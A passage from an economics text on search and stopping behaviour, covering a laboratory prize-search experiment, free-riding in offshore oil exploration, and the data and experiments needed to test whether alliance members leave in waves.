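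These participants responded sensibly to the prizes they found. They moved an average of 34 positions after a prize below 20 cents, but only 3 after one above 80 cents. Across all the versions with related prizes, only 3.7 per cent of their choices were positions that could not beat their best prize so far.

Participants who knew that at least one position held $1 were also less likely to stop than those who had the same best prize but did not know this. They became choosier as they searched, since each low prize narrowed down where the $1 could be.

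However, the experiment does not test the drawdown rule. Participants could jump to any position, so a bad result was a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a company on a Brownian path has to move through the bad stretch or give up. In addition, a company that follows a drawdown rule always ends by going back to an earlier result, but only 14 per cent of searches ended that way among participants who knew about the $1 prize.

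A direct test could show participants a path that moves up or down by 5 cents at each step, with equal probability, and charge 1 cent per step. A participant who stops when the path is j steps below its best result can expect a best result of 5j cents and takes j(j + 1) steps on average. The payoff is highest when j is 2, so a participant should stop at a gap of 10 cents, whether the best result is 20 cents or 80. Participants who are waiting for a result that seems good enough would tolerate a wider gap when their best result is low.

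### Waiting for others to drill

Offshore oil exploration is a good place to look for free-riding outside the laboratory, because one company's well reveals something about its neighbours' sites. US offshore leases have given companies five years to start exploring before the site returns to the government. A company may drill late in that period because it hopes to learn from its neighbours' wells or because it expects the oil price to rise, so late drilling does not prove free-riding.

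Neighbours can also give a company a reason to hurry. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, distinguishes between the benefit of learning from others' wells and the harm neighbours do each other when they extract oil. If two companies share a pool, the one that waits may find less oil left. Similar drilling dates could therefore mean that neither effect matters or that the two cancel out.

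In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) fitted a model to UK exploration data to estimate the cost of free-riding. In the model, companies choose between drilling now and waiting to learn from competitors. Hodgson then used the model to simulate how much better the industry would do under other conditions.

In the model, removing the incentive to free-ride raises the industry's surplus by 52 per cent, and perfect information flow raises it by 24 per cent. These figures suggest that free-riding can be costly when the stakes are large, but they measure lost surplus, not the length of the delay. They also depend on how well the model captures what companies believed about their sites and why they waited.

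Hodgson's simulations show that governments face a trade-off too, because stronger property rights over the data from wells lead companies to explore more but make it harder for others to learn from the results.

### What a test of exit waves would need

In all the experiments above, group membership stays fixed throughout a game, and the oil companies search their own sites. This evidence therefore cannot separate the three main reasons several members might leave an alliance together: the loss of a partner's contribution, private information revealed by a departure, and a shock that affects everyone.

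To test the path model, an analyst would first need the precise date each member stopped contributing, which may be earlier than its formal withdrawal. Annual records are too coarse. In the alliance with costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, if one unit of time is ten years, A leaves after about three months on average and B after about nine months, so annual records would often show them leaving together.

The analyst would also need to know each member's running cost and contribution before anyone left, not just the alliance's total spending. They would also need a way to estimate how each member's figures would change in a smaller alliance.

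The third requirement is a dated record of results that every member could see. An analyst could then calculate the gap at each departure and check whether the gap matches the predicted drawdown size. Records of what each member knew privately would also help.

Even with all this, a fall in the product's price could make several members leave at once. Researchers could check for this by looking at similar alliances that faced the same price but lost no member for outside reasons. The most useful departures to study are again those with an outside cause, such as a bankruptcy, including some where someone took over the leaver's work and some where no one did.

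The number of cases needed may be manageable. Suppose 30 per cent of alliances lose another member within a month of such an outside departure, while 10 per cent of similar alliances without one lose a member over the same period. An analyst would need about 60 alliances of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A smaller difference would require many more.

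A laboratory experiment could create the right cases directly. Suppose two participants search the path with 5-cent steps, and each pays 0.3 cents per step while both are searching and 1 cent when alone. Each should stop at a gap of 40 cents with a partner and 10 cents alone. The computer could remove one participant at random when the gap reaches 20 cents. If the remaining participant's cost rises to 1 cent per step, they should leave at once. If the experimenter keeps it at 0.3 cents, they should continue. Both participants have seen every result and know that the removal is random, so only the loss of the partner's contribution could explain a difference between the two cases.
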